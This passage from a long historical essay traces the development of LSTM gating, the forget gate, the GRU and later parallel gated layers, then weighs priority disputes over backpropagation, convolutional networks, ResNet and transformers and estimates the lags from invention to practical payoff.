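The article explains more clearly than the thesis why a constant error flow is not enough. Without an input gate, the same incoming weight must let in one important item and keep out all later ones, so training gives it conflicting updates. The outgoing weight has the same problem, because it must deliver the stored value when the network needs it and keep it from interfering at other times. A gate resolves each conflict by making the effective weight depend on the situation.

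All the tasks were artificial. In the "adding problem", for instance, the network reads a long list of random numbers, two of them marked, and then has to give the sum of those two. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that LSTM could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps, even with noisy inputs, and that it solved tasks no earlier recurrent network had solved. They had reason to choose their tasks carefully, because they had found that they could solve many of their rivals' benchmark problems faster by guessing weights at random until a network worked.

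These experiments clearly meet the standard for a working demonstration of the first three items, since the method was meant to bridge long gaps. They were a poor guide to its practical value, because a program that could add two marked numbers had no commercial use.

Hochreiter wrote the German thesis and was first author on the English report four years later, so his gates, unlike Zhang's convolutional network, did not depend on a foreign reader finding them.

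### The forget gate and the full gradient

A cell that adds to its content without ever erasing it can saturate in a long stream. If it adds 0.05 at every step, it contains 50 after 1,000 steps. Tanh is flat at 50, so the cell's output no longer responds to its content and the error signal can't reach that content. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had described this drift in the 1996 report. They recommended starting with the input gate nearly closed, which they found sufficient early in training. They could also reset the cells to zero between sequences, because their tasks consisted of separate sequences.

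Many real inputs have no marked ends. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) took benchmark problems that LSTM could solve and joined the sequences into a continuous stream without marked ends. Every algorithm they tried failed, including LSTM. They then replaced the fixed self-connection with a forget gate, which lets the cell learn when to reset itself. In the example above, a forget gate at 0.9 would make the content level off at 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5. They reported that the network with this gate "easily" solved the continuous problems. They published the work first in a technical report and a conference paper in 1999, and then in a journal in October 2000. These are the earliest known documents with all four features.

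The forget gate removed the guarantee of constant error flow that Hochreiter had protected in 1991. A cell that erases its content also blocks the error signal at that point. The network loses little if the erased content was irrelevant, but it has to learn what is irrelevant.

Training changed next. The 1997 method cut off the error signal as soon as it left a cell through a gate or the cell's input. This kept the computation per step proportional to the number of weights and avoided storing the whole sequence. But if a gate opened wrongly because another cell had sent it the wrong information several steps earlier, the network could not trace the error back to that cell. In 2005 Alex Graves and Schmidhuber trained LSTM with the complete gradient, on a standard collection of recorded American speech. Klaus Greff and colleagues later pointed out that a programmer can check the complete gradient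 against the effect of small changes to the weights. A bug in a truncated gradient is much harder to find, because even a correctly programmed one differs from the true slope.

Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU) in 2014, as part of a translation system. It has no separate memory cell. Its state h follows

hₜ = zₜ × hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) × new material,

so one gate z does the work of both the forget gate and the input gate, and the unit has to make room for whatever it takes in. A second gate controls how much of the old state goes into computing the new material. The formula is Mozer's with one change, which is that the network now sets the constant afresh at every step. Cho and colleagues said that LSTM had motivated their unit, so the GRU is a simplification and not an independent rediscovery.

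### A setting that people stopped mentioning

Gers and colleagues recommended starting the forget gate with a positive bias so that it would be mostly open. If all weights and biases start near zero, the gate starts near σ(0) = 0.5. The cell then loses about half of its content at every step, and about a millionth of the error signal remains after 20 steps. A bias of 1 raises the gate's starting value to 0.73, which leaves about 0.002 of the signal after 20 steps. A bias of 2 raises it to 0.88, which leaves about 0.08.

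Fifteen years later, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, found that recent LSTM papers did not mention the advice and that many practitioners did not know it. They warned that people could wrongly conclude that LSTM cannot learn long-range connections. They discovered the importance of the bias while searching for a better design than LSTM. Their program tried more than 10,000 designs, with about 230,000 combinations of settings, and none consistently beat both LSTM and the GRU.

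Their results also show the effect of removing a gate. The first task was to add or subtract two numbers of up to eight digits, written with distracting letters in between, and the second was to predict the next character in computer-generated XML code. Both scores are percentages of correct predictions. The third column gives the perplexity of their largest networks on newspaper text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the network has for each word, so lower is better.

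| Network | Arithmetic | XML | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 29.5 | 32.1 | 97.7 |
| LSTM | 89.2 | 42.5 | 81.4 |
| LSTM with forget bias of 1 | 90.2 | 44.4 | 79.8 |
| LSTM without forget gate | 29.3 | 23.4 | 100.8 |
| LSTM without input gate | 75.1 | 41.4 | 85.1 |
| LSTM without output gate | 86.7 | 42.1 | 82.3 |
| GRU | 89.6 | 46.0 | 91.7 |

Jozefowicz and colleagues wrote that the bias "greatly improves" LSTM, but in these tests it added only one or two percentage points. That was enough for the LSTM to overtake the GRU in arithmetic and close a little over half of the gap on XML. The scores are the best from a large search over settings, including the size of the starting weights, and such a search can partly compensate for a bad bias. Someone who tried only three or four settings might have lost much more. The advice is a good example of a lost recipe detail,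 although this experiment doesn't show how many projects failed for lack of it. The question is less pressing now that Keras, a popular neural network library, adds 1 to the forget bias by default, citing the 2015 paper.

### Which gates the network needs

In the table, an LSTM without a forget gate is no better than a plain recurrent network. The test conditions explain much of this result, so it does not show that the 1997 design was useless. Jozefowicz and colleagues carried the state over from one stretch of training text to the next without resetting it. Gers and colleagues had invented the forget gate for this kind of continuous stream, which the 1997 design was never meant to handle.

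Greff and colleagues ran a broader comparison, also in 2015. They made eight variants of LSTM, each with one part removed or changed, and tested them alongside the standard version on speech, handwriting and music. They tried 200 random choices of settings for each version on each task, for a total of 5,400 runs and about 15 years of processor time. Removing the forget gate significantly worsened the results on all three tasks. So did removing the tanh applied to the cell's output, probably because nothing then limited the output. Removing the input or output gate worsened the results on speech and handwriting but had no significant effect on music. Tying the input gate to the forget gate, as the GRU does, did not significantly worsen the results on any task.

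The two studies agree that the forget gate is important but differ somewhat on the output gate, which Jozefowicz and colleagues considered the least important. Their results are a good reason to include the forget gate as the fourth item in the checklist, even though the name LSTM does not require it. It has the latest date of the parts, and removing it harms the network most. In the larger language networks, removing it raised the perplexity from 81.4 to 100.8, although Jozefowicz and colleagues, going by smaller networks, called it relatively unimportant for language.

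### Gates from the speed of time

Jozefowicz and colleagues had called the LSTM design "ad hoc", a common criticism. In 2018 Corentin Tallec and Yann Ollivier showed how to derive gates from the simple requirement that a network be able to cope with changes in the speed of its input.

Suppose a unit processing a speech recording keeps 0.8 of its content at each step. If the recording is played at half speed, every word takes twice as many steps, so the unit must keep √0.8, or about 0.9, at each step to have the same content left at the same word. A fixed number is enough for a recording at one constant speed. If the speaker slows down and speeds up, the number has to change from step to step, and the network can only compute the change from its input. A multiplier between 0 and 1 computed this way is a gate. The derivation leads directly to a unit that keeps a share 1 − α of its content and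 takes in a share α of new content, as the GRU does. Letting the two shares vary separately gives the LSTM.

The same reasoning gives a rule for the bias. A gate that keeps a share f at each step has a memory of roughly 1/(1 − f) steps, so a memory of T steps needs a bias of ln(T − 1), which is 4.6 for 100 steps. The usual bias of 1 gives a memory of only about four steps, which suggests that the values recommended in 2000 and 2015 were too low for long tasks. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, used this rule for an LSTM whose only gate is the forget gate, and reported that this LSTM outperformed the standard version on several benchmarks.

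The argument came 27 years after Hochreiter's thesis, and he had developed gates in a different way. It shows that a theorist could have derived them in the 1990s with pencil and paper, but nobody is known to have done so. Because people found the argument only after they knew about gates, it is weak evidence of how easy gates were to discover.

### Gating on parallel hardware

LSTM's gates depend on the previous output hₜ₋₁, so the network must finish each step before starting the next. This is a disadvantage on graphics processors. Transformers, which replaced LSTM in most language systems after 2017, process all the items of a training text at once.

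The remedy is to compute the gates from the current input alone. Each step is then c → f × c + u, where f and u (the new material times its gate) are known in advance. Two such steps in a row combine into a single step of the same form:

f₂ × (f₁ × c + u₁) + u₂ = (f₁f₂) × c + (f₂u₁ + u₂).

A processor can combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. It covers 1,024 steps in about 20 rounds, with one sweep to combine the steps and another to fill in the results between them. Researchers used recurrent layers of this type in 2016 and 2017, but interest grew sharply from 2023, when the resources needed to run transformers on long texts had become a serious problem.

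Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba, published in December 2023, came from a different tradition, the mathematics of continuous systems. They proved that in its simplest case their layer is a gated unit that keeps a share 1 − g of its previous state and takes in a share g of the new input, with g computed from the input. In 2024 Hochreiter and colleagues published xLSTM. One version of it drops the dependence on the previous output so that it can run in parallel. The same year Leo Feng and colleagues removed this dependence from the original LSTM and GRU. For sequences of 512 items, they reported training steps well over a hundred times faster than the originals.

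Newer layers store a matrix instead of a list of numbers. Gated DeltaNet, which Songlin Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh presented in 2025, uses a forget gate to fade the entire matrix and a second learned multiplier to replace individual entries. According to akmaier, the basic method of writing to such a matrix goes back to another Munich report of March 1991. Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers of its language model Qwen3-Next in September 2025, and again in Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, has a similar layout but gives each channel of the memory its own forget gate.

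All these layers pass the four-item checklist, which doesn't require a gate to take the previous output as input. Researchers kept the forget gate but dropped the gates' dependence on the previous output, which had made LSTM slow on parallel machines. That dependence was already in the 1997 equations, when running one step after another was normal and had little disadvantage.

### A series of additions

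The documents score as follows.

| Document | State near one | Multipliers | Learned gates | Forget gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams 1986, sigma-pi units | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mozer, around 1990 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hochreiter 1991 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hochreiter and Schmidhuber 1995–97 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gers and colleagues 1999–2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
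| Graves and Schmidhuber 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cho and colleagues 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

From 1991 on, everyone in the table knew the earlier gated work. Hochreiter used his own gates again in the 1995 report, and Schmidhuber was involved in every step until 2005. Unlike backpropagation after Werbos's thesis, the gated network was never a complete method that went unread. In 1991 it had no forget gate and its output gate was untested, and nobody published a way to train it with the full gradient until 2005. Only the bias advice was found, neglected and found again.

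This makes any single starting year misleading. If LSTM is dated to 1991, the lag to a 2015 product includes eight years in which the product's design did not yet exist, while starting in 1999 leaves out the years spent developing that design. A lack of computing time may have slowed that work too, though, as Hochreiter's remark about unfinished comparisons suggests.

The usable recipe is harder to date than the other events. The 2000 article gives the full cell and the bias advice but tests them only on artificial problems. The 2005 article is the best candidate because it uses the full gradient on real speech, a problem companies were already paying to solve, though a reader still needed the 2000 article for the bias advice. A safe example of success by outsiders is a 2012 paper from RWTH Aachen University, in which Martin Sundermeyer, Ralf Schlüter and Hermann Ney used LSTM to predict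 words for speech recognition and got a perplexity about 8 per cent lower than with plain recurrent networks. They had faster machines than a reader in 2005, so their success doesn't show that the recipe was usable then, and the range has to extend to 2012.

| Field | First appearance | Working demonstration | Usable recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best date | 1999 | 1999 | 2005 |
| Date range | 1999–2000 | 1999–2000 | 2000–2012 |
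| Date without a forget gate | 15 June 1991 | 1991 if the tested network had its gate, otherwise 1995–1997 | Not applicable |
| Candidate | Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins | The same | Graves and Schmidhuber, with the bias advice of 2000 |
| Features | 4/4 (1991 thesis 3/4, lacks forget gate) | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Task | Continuous versions of artificial benchmarks | The same | Classifying the sounds in recorded speech |
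| Computer | None found (Sun SPARCstations in 1991) | None found | None found |
| Language | English (1991 thesis in German) | English | English |
| Publication status | Technical report and conference paper, then journal article | The same | Journal article |
| Readership | Mostly the authors' own circle at first | The same | Outside groups by 2012 at the latest |
| Source of the date | Report number and journal issue | The same | Journal issue |

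## Weighing priority claims and separating rediscovery from borrowing

People who argue publicly about who invented these methods often agree on the dates but disagree about what deserves credit. Their disagreement is easy to mistake for one about the facts.

### Four standards of credit

Jürgen Schmidhuber wants to assign credit by publication date. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber (2015) wrote that "the inventor of an important method should get credit for inventing it", and that whoever popularizes it should get credit only for that. In his view, people who unknowingly reinvent a method have done nothing wrong, but they must acknowledge the original once they learn of it. He took this rule from mathematics. It is easy to apply because it requires only a dated document, but it suits theorems better than methods, because a correct proof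 is complete once written down, while a method that is correct on paper may still fail to learn anything.

Yann LeCun credits whoever makes a method work. When Schmidhuber attacked a review that LeCun and two colleagues had published in *Nature*, LeCun replied online. *深度学习大神也撕逼?*, a Chinese blog post about the quarrel, reprints his reply. He agreed that many people had applied the chain rule backwards before 1986, but asked, "did they reduce it to practice and did they manage to make it work?" He compared them to early aeroplane builders. Clément Ader's machine left the ground under its own power in 1890, and other inventors had some success over the next dozen years. In LeCun's view, the Wright brothers are the famous ones because they built the first "fully controllable" machine.

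The comparison helps LeCun less than it seems to, because "fully controllable" is an extra feature in the definition of an aeroplane, and adding a feature can only favour later candidates. His group relied on an extra feature in the same way in 1989, when it named backpropagation as the notable difference between its convolutional network and Fukushima's neocognitron. The neocognitron had already run on a computer and learned to tell digits apart, so LeCun's objection to the early inventors of backpropagation, that they never made it work, does not apply to Fukushima.

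David Rumelhart judged priority by whether anyone had put a discovery to use. Liu, in an essay on the history of backpropagation, quotes a 1995 interview in which Rumelhart said of the earlier discoveries, including those in control theory, that "no one had really done anything with them". Control engineers had used theirs extensively, so he presumably meant that nobody had used them to train networks. He counted at least three independent discoveries and admitted that his group might have searched the literature better. His standard disadvantages people who had the method but no audience, such as Paul Werbos, who spent years trying to publish. It makes his claim weaker because editors and officials stopped him.

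Geoffrey Hinton claims less than the others. In 2020 he wrote that Rumelhart had invented backpropagation independently, long after people in other fields had, and that his own part was to "clearly demonstrate that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations". In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, he similarly said he had been involved in introducing the method and in showing that it learned good representations for words. The family-tree experiment of 1986 supports his claim. Because the claim is about a particular demonstration, an earlier derivation by someone else would not refute it.

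### The *Nature* review and the Honda Prize

LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton published the review, *Deep Learning*, in May 2015. Schmidhuber replied in June with nine objections. One was that they had failed to mention the inventors of backpropagation, although he noted in the same paragraph that they had cited Werbos's 1974 thesis. This objection holds only if Seppo Linnainmaa was an inventor of backpropagation and Werbos, in 1974, was not. Schmidhuber's reason for excluding Werbos was that the thesis did not have Linnainmaa's efficient form of the backward pass, which a reader can check in the thesis. But Schmidhuber had himself written in 2014 that Linnainmaa made no reference to neural networks, and reading the documents can't settle whether the definition of backpropagation requires a network.

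Schmidhuber also objected, as misleading, to the statement that most researchers in computer vision and machine learning had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012. In 2011 his group's network had won a traffic-sign recognition contest, and by his account it did twice as well as people and three times as well as the nearest rival program, which LeCun had co-written. LeCun replied that for over 15 years he had seen countless papers on convolutional networks rejected or ignored, and that earlier successes had attracted little interest. Both can be right, because the contest shows that the method worked and the rejections suggest that few people cared. Counting the papers on convolutional networks at the main vision conferences each year would test the claim properly, but neither man offered a count.

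The next quarrel began with a press release, the Honda Foundation's *The Honda Prize 2019 Awarded to Dr. Geoffrey Hinton* (2019). The foundation listed backpropagation among the technologies Hinton had "created" and wrote that he and his collaborators had introduced it in 1986. In a footnote, it defined backpropagation as an efficient procedure for computing how to change a network's connection strengths to reduce its error. Werbos had described such a procedure for networks no later than 1982, so the claim that it was introduced in 1986 was wrong even by the foundation's own definition.

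In April 2020 Schmidhuber published a critique listing six attributions he considered false or misleading. Hinton answered on Reddit, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He added that press reports to the contrary were completely wrong, and that his group had failed to cite earlier inventors because it did not know the history. The two men therefore agreed on the original question, whether Hinton had invented backpropagation. They could still disagree about whether he had done enough to correct the record, which only Schmidhuber's standard, of the four, requires.

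Hinton's University of Toronto biography helps sustain the confusion by describing him as one of the researchers who "introduced" backpropagation. "Introduced" can mean "invented" or "brought to people who did not have it". A journalist in a hurry will probably assume the first meaning, but only the second fits the documents.

### The Nobel Prize of 2024

In October 2024 John Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with neural networks. The University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024) describes Hinton's share as recognition for Boltzmann machines and artificial neural networks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, argued that Werbos had priority in backpropagation. In his view Werbos had failed only at marketing, and marketing doesn't establish priority. Voltaire promoted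 Newton's discoveries on the Continent without becoming their discoverer. This is a good argument about backpropagation, but it has less force against a prize that honoured Boltzmann machines. Marcus himself found it unclear exactly what Hinton had won for.

An editorial in Japan's *Asahi Shimbun* said that Japanese researchers should also have won. Hsiung, who has led an oral history project on Fukushima and his laboratory, sets out the case for Shun'ichi Amari. In 1972 Amari described a learning algorithm for associative memory, in which a network recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. The algorithm was mathematically equivalent to the one in Hopfield's 1982 paper. Schmidhuber's *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* traces the network itself, without the learning, to the physicists Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising in the 1920s.

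Anyone can check by algebra that Amari's and Hopfield's equations are equivalent, so the dispute is about what the prize was for. Amari published the equations ten years earlier, but Hopfield has the better claim if the prize rewards connecting them with physics and starting a wave of research. Hsiung accepts that there were cogent arguments that the winners suited the physics category. Nobel rules allow at most three winners, so the committee could have added Amari or Fukushima but not both. Amari's 1967 and 1972 articles appeared in English in American engineering journals, so the language barrier that may have hidden Zhang's convolutional network can't explain why so few people credited them.

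### The claims of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, after a newspaper profile presented LeCun as a lone genius, Marcus wrote that LeCun had neither invented convolutional networks nor been the first to train them with backpropagation. He credited Fukushima with the invention and Wei Zhang with adding backpropagation in 1988, in a Japanese paper with an English abstract. The credit to Fukushima is right if the definition of a convolutional network leaves out backpropagation. The credit to Zhang is less secure, because the small network that distinguished a T from a C had combined shared weights with backpropagation two years earlier. Zhang comes first only if the definition requires two-dimensional input and several stages but not downsampling, and it still needs to be confirmed that his network had several stages.

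Marcus also wrote that LeCun rarely mentions his predecessors, but the record is mixed. LeCun's group cited Fukushima and Alex Waibel in 1989 but not Zhang, and Marcus found no mention of Zhang in LeCun's most cited survey.

The argument about residual networks concerns a simple change to a layer. A residual connection adds the layer's input x to whatever the layer computes,

y = x + F(x),

so part of the error signal passes back through the layer undiminished. Schmidhuber (2025), in *Who invented deep residual learning?*, gave a timeline of the idea and noted that the most cited scientific article of this century is about it. That article introduced ResNet, which Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft released in December 2015. In a further essay of June 2026, which akmaier summarises, Schmidhuber traced ResNet back to Hochreiter's 1991 thesis through LSTM and the Highway Networks that his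 own group published in May 2015.

Nobody disputes those dates. A highway layer computes

y = T × H(x) + C × x,

where T and C are gates, and with both gates at 1 it becomes a residual layer. But the inventors of Highway Networks usually set C to 1 − T, which prevents both from being 1 at once. ResNet is therefore a special case of their general formula but not of the version they mainly tested. The step back to 1991 requires a looser definition, because Hochreiter's connection carried a value from one moment to the next within a unit, whereas ResNet's carries one past a layer. A looser definition also lets in older rivals. Liu finds residual connections in a diagram in Frank Rosenblatt's book of 1962, 29 years before Hochreiter's thesis.

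The claim about transformers depends even more on the definition. A transformer stores a key k and a value v for each item it has read, compares a query q with every key, and mixes the values according to how well their keys match. The simplest way to do this, called linear attention, outputs

Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = W q, with W = Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ.

On the right-hand side, each item adds one product to a matrix W, which is then applied to the query. In a report dated 26 March 1991, Schmidhuber described a network that changes another network's weights by adding such products. He and two colleagues proved the equivalence in 2021.

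The 2017 transformer replaces each match score in this formula with its exponential and divides by the total. If two keys match the query with scores of 3 and 1, linear attention mixes their values in the ratio 3 to 1, while the exponential makes the ratio about 7.4 to 1, which favours the best match more strongly. According to akmaier, the 2017 design also combined multiple attention heads, information about word order, normalisation, a training recipe and a layout suited to the hardware. The evidence supports 1991 as a date for linear attention without normalisation. Schmidhuber calls that system "the first kind of Transformer", which is accurate only if the term leaves out most of the features that distinguished the 2017 design.

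### How to test a claim

*Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, by Schmidhuber, claims that Amari published stochastic gradient descent for deep networks in 1967, and that an implementation with his student Saito learned internal representations. This claim is a useful exercise in weighing priority because it is important and still unresolved.

The first step is to read the original sources. Amari's 1967 article gives the learning rule in English, and his Japanese book of the following year reports the experiment. The two need separate records because the rule in the article and the experiment in the book may not match exactly. The next step is to find a page for each item on the checklist. For Amari, the doubtful item is the single backward pass, so the reader should look for the place where the derivation reuses an output error to correct the hidden weights.

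One should then restate the claim without modern terms. "Internal representations" comes from the title of the 1985 report by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, and using it for work of the 1960s suggests a resemblance before anyone has checked for one. The plainer question is whether the weights in both adjustable layers changed and the error fell. In a more extreme case, a thread quoted by Gwern, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht credits Bill Highleyman, who worked on character recognition around 1960, with inventing convolutional neural networks in his doctoral project. The plain questions here are whether Highleyman moved one set of weights across the image, whether a program learned those weights, and how many stages there were. A single fixed template moved across the image would score only three out of six.

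The next thing to weigh is the claimant's interest, which is a reason to check a claim but not to reject it. Six of Schmidhuber's nine objections to the *Nature* review involve work by himself or his group, and Marcus spends much of his article on LeCun complaining that LeCun had failed to credit Marcus's criticisms of language models. Both men, however, name documents that others can look up. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more trust, which is why Hinton's denial is such good evidence. Schmidhuber gains nothing directly if Amari was first, although Amari's priority would weaken the position of people Schmidhuber has argued with for years.

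Finally, one looks for testimony against the claim. Rumelhart believed that Amari had found the method but had not done anything with it, and LeCun wrote that nobody had demonstrated a working version before the mid-1980s. If the Japanese book describes a successful run with the full method, both were mistaken. Neither mentioned having read the book, and both had a stake in the later date, so their testimony is weak. The claim remains unresolved until someone who reads Japanese reports what the derivation and experiment contain.

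### Telling rediscovery from borrowing

Two people with the same idea may have found it separately, or one may have got it from the other. Dates can rule out some borrowing, since nobody can copy a document that does not exist yet. Other checks are whether the later author cited the earlier one, could read the language of the earlier work, shared a teacher with its author, or exchanged letters or visits with them. Differences in purpose and notation also suggest independence. None of these tests is conclusive, and a missing citation is the weakest evidence, because neither a person who borrowed without credit nor a person who never saw the original would have cited it.

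The reverse mode suits these tests well because Griewank lists so many people who arrived at it, from the 1960s to 1987. The judgements in the table are provisional.

| Work | Purpose | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hachtel and colleagues, 1960s | Electronic circuits | Used the costate equation of control theory | Probably borrowed in part |
| Linnainmaa, 1970 | Rounding errors | Different purpose, though he had studied some optimisation | Probably independent |
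| Ostrowski and colleagues, 1971 | Chemical processes | In use before Linnainmaa's thesis | Independent of Linnainmaa |
| Werbos, 1971–74 | A theory of the mind, then forecasting | Had studied control, with a control theorist on his committee | Uncertain |
| Speelpenning, 1980 | Efficient code for derivatives | Reached it through compiler design | Probably independent |
| Rumelhart, 1982 | Training networks | Roundabout derivation from an older learning rule | Independent |
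| Baur and Strassen, 1983 | Gradients of rational functions | Different problem and setting | Probably independent |
| Griewank, 1987 | Optimisation | A colleague's challenge pointed to the result | Partly independent |

Gary Hachtel's group used the control theory term "costate", so its members had probably adapted a known tool to circuits rather than discovering it independently. Weather forecasters and oceanographers, who were among the early users of the reverse mode, may have done the same, since they called their programs adjoint codes, another term from that tradition.

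Linnainmaa had come across optimisation in his studies at Helsinki, but Griewank reports that it did not interest him much. He did not promote the method as a way to get gradients, as someone who had taken it from control theory probably would have.

Werbos's case is harder to judge. According to Liu, he took a minor in decision and control for his master's degree, and the control theorist Yu-Chi Ho sat on his doctoral committee, so he could have borrowed the method from control theory. But Werbos remembered Ho expressing doubts, which would be odd if Ho had recognised the method as his own field's technique. Werbos also recalled that Stephen Grossberg, another possible sponsor, told him that his work was either already done or wrong. If that is accurate, Grossberg warned him of possible predecessors before he finished his thesis, though apparently without naming them.

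His recollections also show how an idea can spread without leaving citations. He said that he had built the backward pass into a statistics program at MIT, and that it was first published in the program's manual. At a party, someone told him a rumour that somebody had found a way to calculate all the derivatives in a single pass. Anyone who heard that rumour and worked out the details would have seemed to be an independent inventor.

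Rumelhart's clumsy derivation suggests that he found the method independently. He reached it by extending the Widrow–Hoff rule and only afterwards recognised the result as gradient descent, whereas a borrower would have had the shorter derivation to hand. Griewank calls his own discovery a rediscovery, which is easy to believe because it loses him some credit. However, the challenge that prompted it suggests that Jorge Moré, the colleague who set it, already knew how little computation gradients could require, perhaps from Philip Wolfe's 1982 article, so Griewank may have had to find only the method.

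Even on a strict reading, four or five people seem to have discovered the reverse mode independently, not counting the control engineers of 1960.

### Theories of multiple discovery

In the 1922 article "Are Inventions Inevitable?", the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, among them calculus and natural selection. They reasoned that talented people are probably about as common in one generation as in the next, while the stock of knowledge and tools keeps growing. Once the parts of an invention exist, somebody is likely to put them together, so the invention depends less on any particular genius than it seems to.

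In 1961 Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries by one person are what need explaining. He thought many of those would have been multiples too if rivals had not dropped their work when they saw the result in print. With Elinor Barber he studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two people, 51 involved three, and two involved nine.

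The psychologist Dean Simonton showed that such counts need not mean that any discovery was inevitable. If many people try and each has a small chance of success, the probability that exactly n of them succeed is roughly

P(n) = e^(−μ) μⁿ / n!,

where μ is the average number of successes per possible discovery. In this model the ratio of triples to pairs is μ/3. Merton's ratio of 51 to 179 therefore gives a μ of about 0.85. With that value, 43 per cent of the possible discoveries go unmade in the period, one person makes another 36 per cent, and only 21 per cent are multiples. A long list of duplicates is thus compatible with a world in which people miss a large share of what they could have found. (Nobody can check the 43 per cent directly, since there is no list of discoveries that were never made.)

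The model underestimates how many ideas are discovered by many people. From Merton's 179 pairs, it predicts about 0.0003 discoveries with nine discoverers, but he recorded two. The reverse mode was also discovered many times, so its μ must have been far above the average. Two likely reasons are that people in many fields needed it and that news of it spread poorly between those fields. In a model that Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed in 1983, each discovery makes another less likely because news of it spreads, but this had little effect for the reverse mode.

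Names are a poor guide to who came first. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed, half in jest, that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer, a law he credited to Merton. Griewank mentions that many computer scientists know the reverse mode as the Baur–Strassen method, after a 1983 article. The Hopfield network also fits the law. People usually name a method after the version they learned, so the name is better evidence of what they had read than of who was first. Liu similarly remarks about backpropagation that credit in science usually goes to the last person to reinvent something.

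### What repeated rediscovery shows about compute

Repeated rediscovery is good evidence that an idea was within reach. People trained in numerical analysis, compiler design and psychology all found the reverse mode with ordinary calculus, once they had a problem that called for it. Most people who knew the same calculus didn't find the method because they had no such problem.

The repeated rediscovery also shows that communication failed, though perhaps less badly than the length of the list suggests. Linnainmaa's results were available in English from 1976, and someone who had read them could have spared Griewank from working out the method again in 1987. But the derivation is short, and a good mathematician may work it out faster than he could find it in the journals of five other fields under unfamiliar names. Repeated rediscovery of a long and difficult method would be stronger evidence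 of a breakdown.

Repeated rediscovery of a method doesn't show that people kept losing it because their computers were too slow. A method can be forgotten because nobody reads about it or because nobody has the compute to use it, and others can rediscover it later in either case. To tell these cases apart, we need evidence from someone who knew the method, considered using it and gave up because it required too much compute. The independent discoverers can't provide that evidence about the earlier versions, because they didn't know those versions existed.

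The dates also don't point to a minimum amount of computing power needed to find the method. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it grew about 12,000-fold between Henry Kelley's paper in 1960 and Griewank's rediscovery in 1987, and people found the reverse mode at both ends of that range and several times in between. Computers probably helped create the demand. Only people who already have a computer need to deal with rounding errors in long programs, compiled code or simulated chemical plants, which may be why the known discoveries start around 1960 although the chain rule dates from the seventeenth century. But that only means that the discoverers needed some computing, not that they had too little.

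## Calculating the lag from each candidate date

The three histories give nine start dates, one for each combination of method and event. A lag is the payoff year minus one of these dates, so it depends as much on the choice of payoff year as on the choice of start date, though people argue far less about the payoff year.

### Choosing the payoff

In 1998 LeCun and his colleagues wrote that American banks had been using the team's cheque reader since June 1996, and that it was reading millions of cheques a day. By most standards that is large-scale success, but accounts of the lag between the invention of convolutional networks and their success usually end in 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Choosing 2012 instead of 1996 adds 16 years to the lag, which is as long as the gap between Linnainmaa's thesis and the *Nature* paper on backpropagation.

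The right end date for the lag depends on the question. The method was in practical use by 1996, but most computer vision researchers adopted it only after 2012. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5, the design behind the cheque reader. A lag that ends in 2012 therefore measures the wait for a network that could classify photographs, not the wait for the first useful network.

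The lag for gated recurrence has to be measured to different successes, because neither LeNet-5 nor AlexNet had gates. Google switched its voice search to LSTM networks in September 2015 and a year later announced a translation system built from them, starting with Chinese to English. Both were mass-market products. An alternative more like AlexNet's win is 2009, when LSTM networks from Schmidhuber's group won three handwriting recognition contests.

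An economist might end the lag much later, when the invention affects productivity. *Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003), a review of research on long economic cycles, describes a study in which Silverberg and a colleague found that innovative activity predicted productivity growth well, but only 20 to 30 years ahead. He explains that an innovation affects the economy only once it has spread. By that standard, the networks of 2012 would affect productivity in the 2030s at the earliest.

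A sensible way to choose the end date is to set a threshold of scale before looking at any dates, then take the first event that reaches it. It has to be the first because later systems keep using the same methods. Alibaba's language model of February 2026 uses gated recurrence, for example, and ending there would add ten years to the lag. The method must also have been essential to the success, meaning that the system would have failed without it. When comparing several methods, the payoffs should be of the same kind, either all contests or all products.

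### The lags for the three methods

The table gives the lag in years from the best start date in each dating record. The brackets show how much the lag could change if that date is wrong, based on the earliest and latest dates in the record. For backpropagation, this range includes Amari's unresolved claim to 1967. A dash marks a payoff that doesn't test the method.

| Method and start event | Start | Cheques, 1996 | ImageNet, 2012 | Voice search, 2015 | Translation, 2016 |
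|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, first appearance | 1974 | 22 (14 to 29) | 38 (30 to 45) | 41 (33 to 48) | 42 (34 to 49) |
| Backpropagation, working demonstration | 1985 | 11 (11 to 29) | 27 (27 to 45) | 30 (30 to 48) | 31 (31 to 49) |
| Backpropagation, usable recipe | 1986 | 10 (−2 to 10) | 26 (14 to 26) | 29 (17 to 29) | 30 (18 to 30) |
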